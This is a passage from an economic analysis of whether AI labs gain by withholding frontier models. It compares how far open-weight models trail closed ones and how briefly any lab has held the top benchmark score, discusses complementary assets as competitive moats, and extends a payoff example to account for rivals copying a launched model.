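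Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from a list that is not based on fame, as Cunningham and colleagues did with drug projects and Torrisi and colleagues with patent applications. Both methods miss inventions that firms kept secret. The eight cases are therefore better evidence of how capable rivals respond to shelving than of how often shelving succeeds.

### How long an AI lead lasts

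Researchers score most of the important AI models that companies release, and these scores give a less selective measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the most capable models on average. By May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index.

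The lag looks longer if one converts the points into time. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, because the gap was larger on private tests. But some private tests use outside hosting companies' versions of open models, which may perform worse than the originals, and this would exaggerate the gap.

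The lag also varies with the skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. When AISI ran its own hacking tests on two Chinese models, it found a difference between short tasks and long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model at short tasks. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not the best even when it came out. AISI warned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

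Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, which is easier than finding a flaw from scratch. Still, less than seven months after Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview, a model that anyone can download could do some of what had led to the restriction.

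These studies measure how far open models trail closed ones. A leading lab's lead over another leading lab is usually shorter. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May show which company had the highest-scoring released model:

| Leader | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
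| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 70 |
| Google | 19 February 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | at least 19 May 2026 | 75 or more |

Some of these changes may be noise. When OpenAI retook the lead in December, its best model was less than one point ahead of Google's, and Epoch AI's margins of error for such models span about 10 points. But a difference too small to measure means customers had a comparable alternative. These leads are a rough guide to catch-up times, because the scores exclude all labs' unreleased models.

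The evidence suggests that if a lab withholds a model only slightly better than its rivals', a rival will probably sell a comparable one within weeks or a few months. A comparable model that anyone can download may take four to seven months, or longer after a large advance such as Mythos Preview.

### What could protect an AI company

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new companies out of generative AI for long, but that control of other resources may. They use the economist David Teece's 1986 framework, which separates a firm's control over the knowledge behind an invention from its control over complementary assets, the other things it needs to make money from the invention.

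Patents are probably weak protection for AI models. Google's researchers described the transformer in a public paper, much of machine learning may be too abstract to patent, and the field changes faster than patent offices examine applications. Secrecy works better for a while. A developer can hide its model's parameters and training data, and some of the skill of training a model comes from trial and error that textbooks do not cover. This protection weakens as engineers change employers.

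Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets:

- computing power and the systems to manage it
- the capacity to run a model for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- the tests that people use to judge models
- large amounts of data that are not public
- feedback from users, which can improve the model and attract more users.

They expect a few large companies to control these assets and confine newcomers to building applications on top of their models. Companies have kept markets this way after losing control of the underlying knowledge. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominated synthetic insulin more than twenty years after its patents expired, thanks to their brands and distribution. The Llama leak also partly supports the argument, because outside developers quickly built on the model but most customers kept using the large companies' models.

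The paper's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and the part about newcomers has held up less well than the part about secrecy. Moonshot and Z.ai have since built their own models, not just applications, and those models trail the leaders by months. Azoulay and colleagues also hoped that one large company, perhaps Meta, would keep the market open by publishing its models. But in April 2026 Meta offered its new Muse Spark model only through its own service, and by then Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open models.

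Even if the argument is right, complementary assets would protect the leading companies only as a group. Several have the computing power, customers and data to sell a frontier model, so a company that withholds one cannot rely on these assets to stop another from launching its equivalent. The assets do make waiting less risky, as they did for Google and Gillette.

A lab that withholds a model may weaken some of these assets, though. It gets no public feedback on that model and less experience running it for many customers. It can still learn from its staff and any partners it gives access to.

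Azoulay and colleagues also warn that strict safety rules could strengthen the leading companies, since newcomers would struggle to afford to comply. They compare this with GDPR, the European privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

### Adding copying to the payoff example

A firm's launch often makes a rival's launch more likely, because the rival can learn how to build the product, for instance through distillation, or see that customers want it, as Google did after ChatGPT launched. The earlier worked example left out this effect and treated a rival as equally likely to launch whether or not the firm did.

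With a probability p of a rival's launch, shelving earned 100 − 60p on average and launching earned 90 − 30p. Suppose that launching raises that probability to 80 percent, and let q be the probability if the firm shelves. Then:

- shelving earns 100 − 60q on average
- launching earns 90 − 30 × 0.8, or 66.

Shelving earns more than launching if 60q is less than 34, which means q must be below about 57 percent. Without copying, the limit was one third. If q is 50 percent, for instance, shelving earns 70 and launching earns 66, though launching would have earned 75 if it had not helped the rival.

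More generally, if launching raises the rival's chance to r, shelving pays as long as q is below 1/6 + r/2:

| Rival's chance if the firm launches | Shelving pays if the rival's chance otherwise is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 67% |

A lab that can use the model internally has even more reason to wait. Being the model's only user is worth an extra 12 a year, which raises the limit at r = 80 percent to about 77 percent.

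The example leaves out the time it takes to copy a product. If a rival that would not otherwise have launched needs six months to copy it, the firm earns 75 that year instead of 60, and the limit falls from 57 to 49 percent. A clearly worse copy would have a similar effect, since fewer customers would leave.

The example also covers only one year and two choices. Customers who leave because a firm shelved its best product may not come back, which makes shelving less attractive over a longer period. A lab can also sell access to selected organisations, or sell a weaker model trained on the withheld one. Either could earn some of the money a launch would while giving rivals less to copy.

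The example also omits harm to other people. A lab that cares about this harm may shelve a model even when q is above the limit. But waiting prevents less of that harm if a rival is almost certain to release something similar soon.

Finally, a firm has to guess q. Anthropic's Logan Graham overestimated by months how long a rival would need to match Mythos Preview at ordinary hacking tasks.
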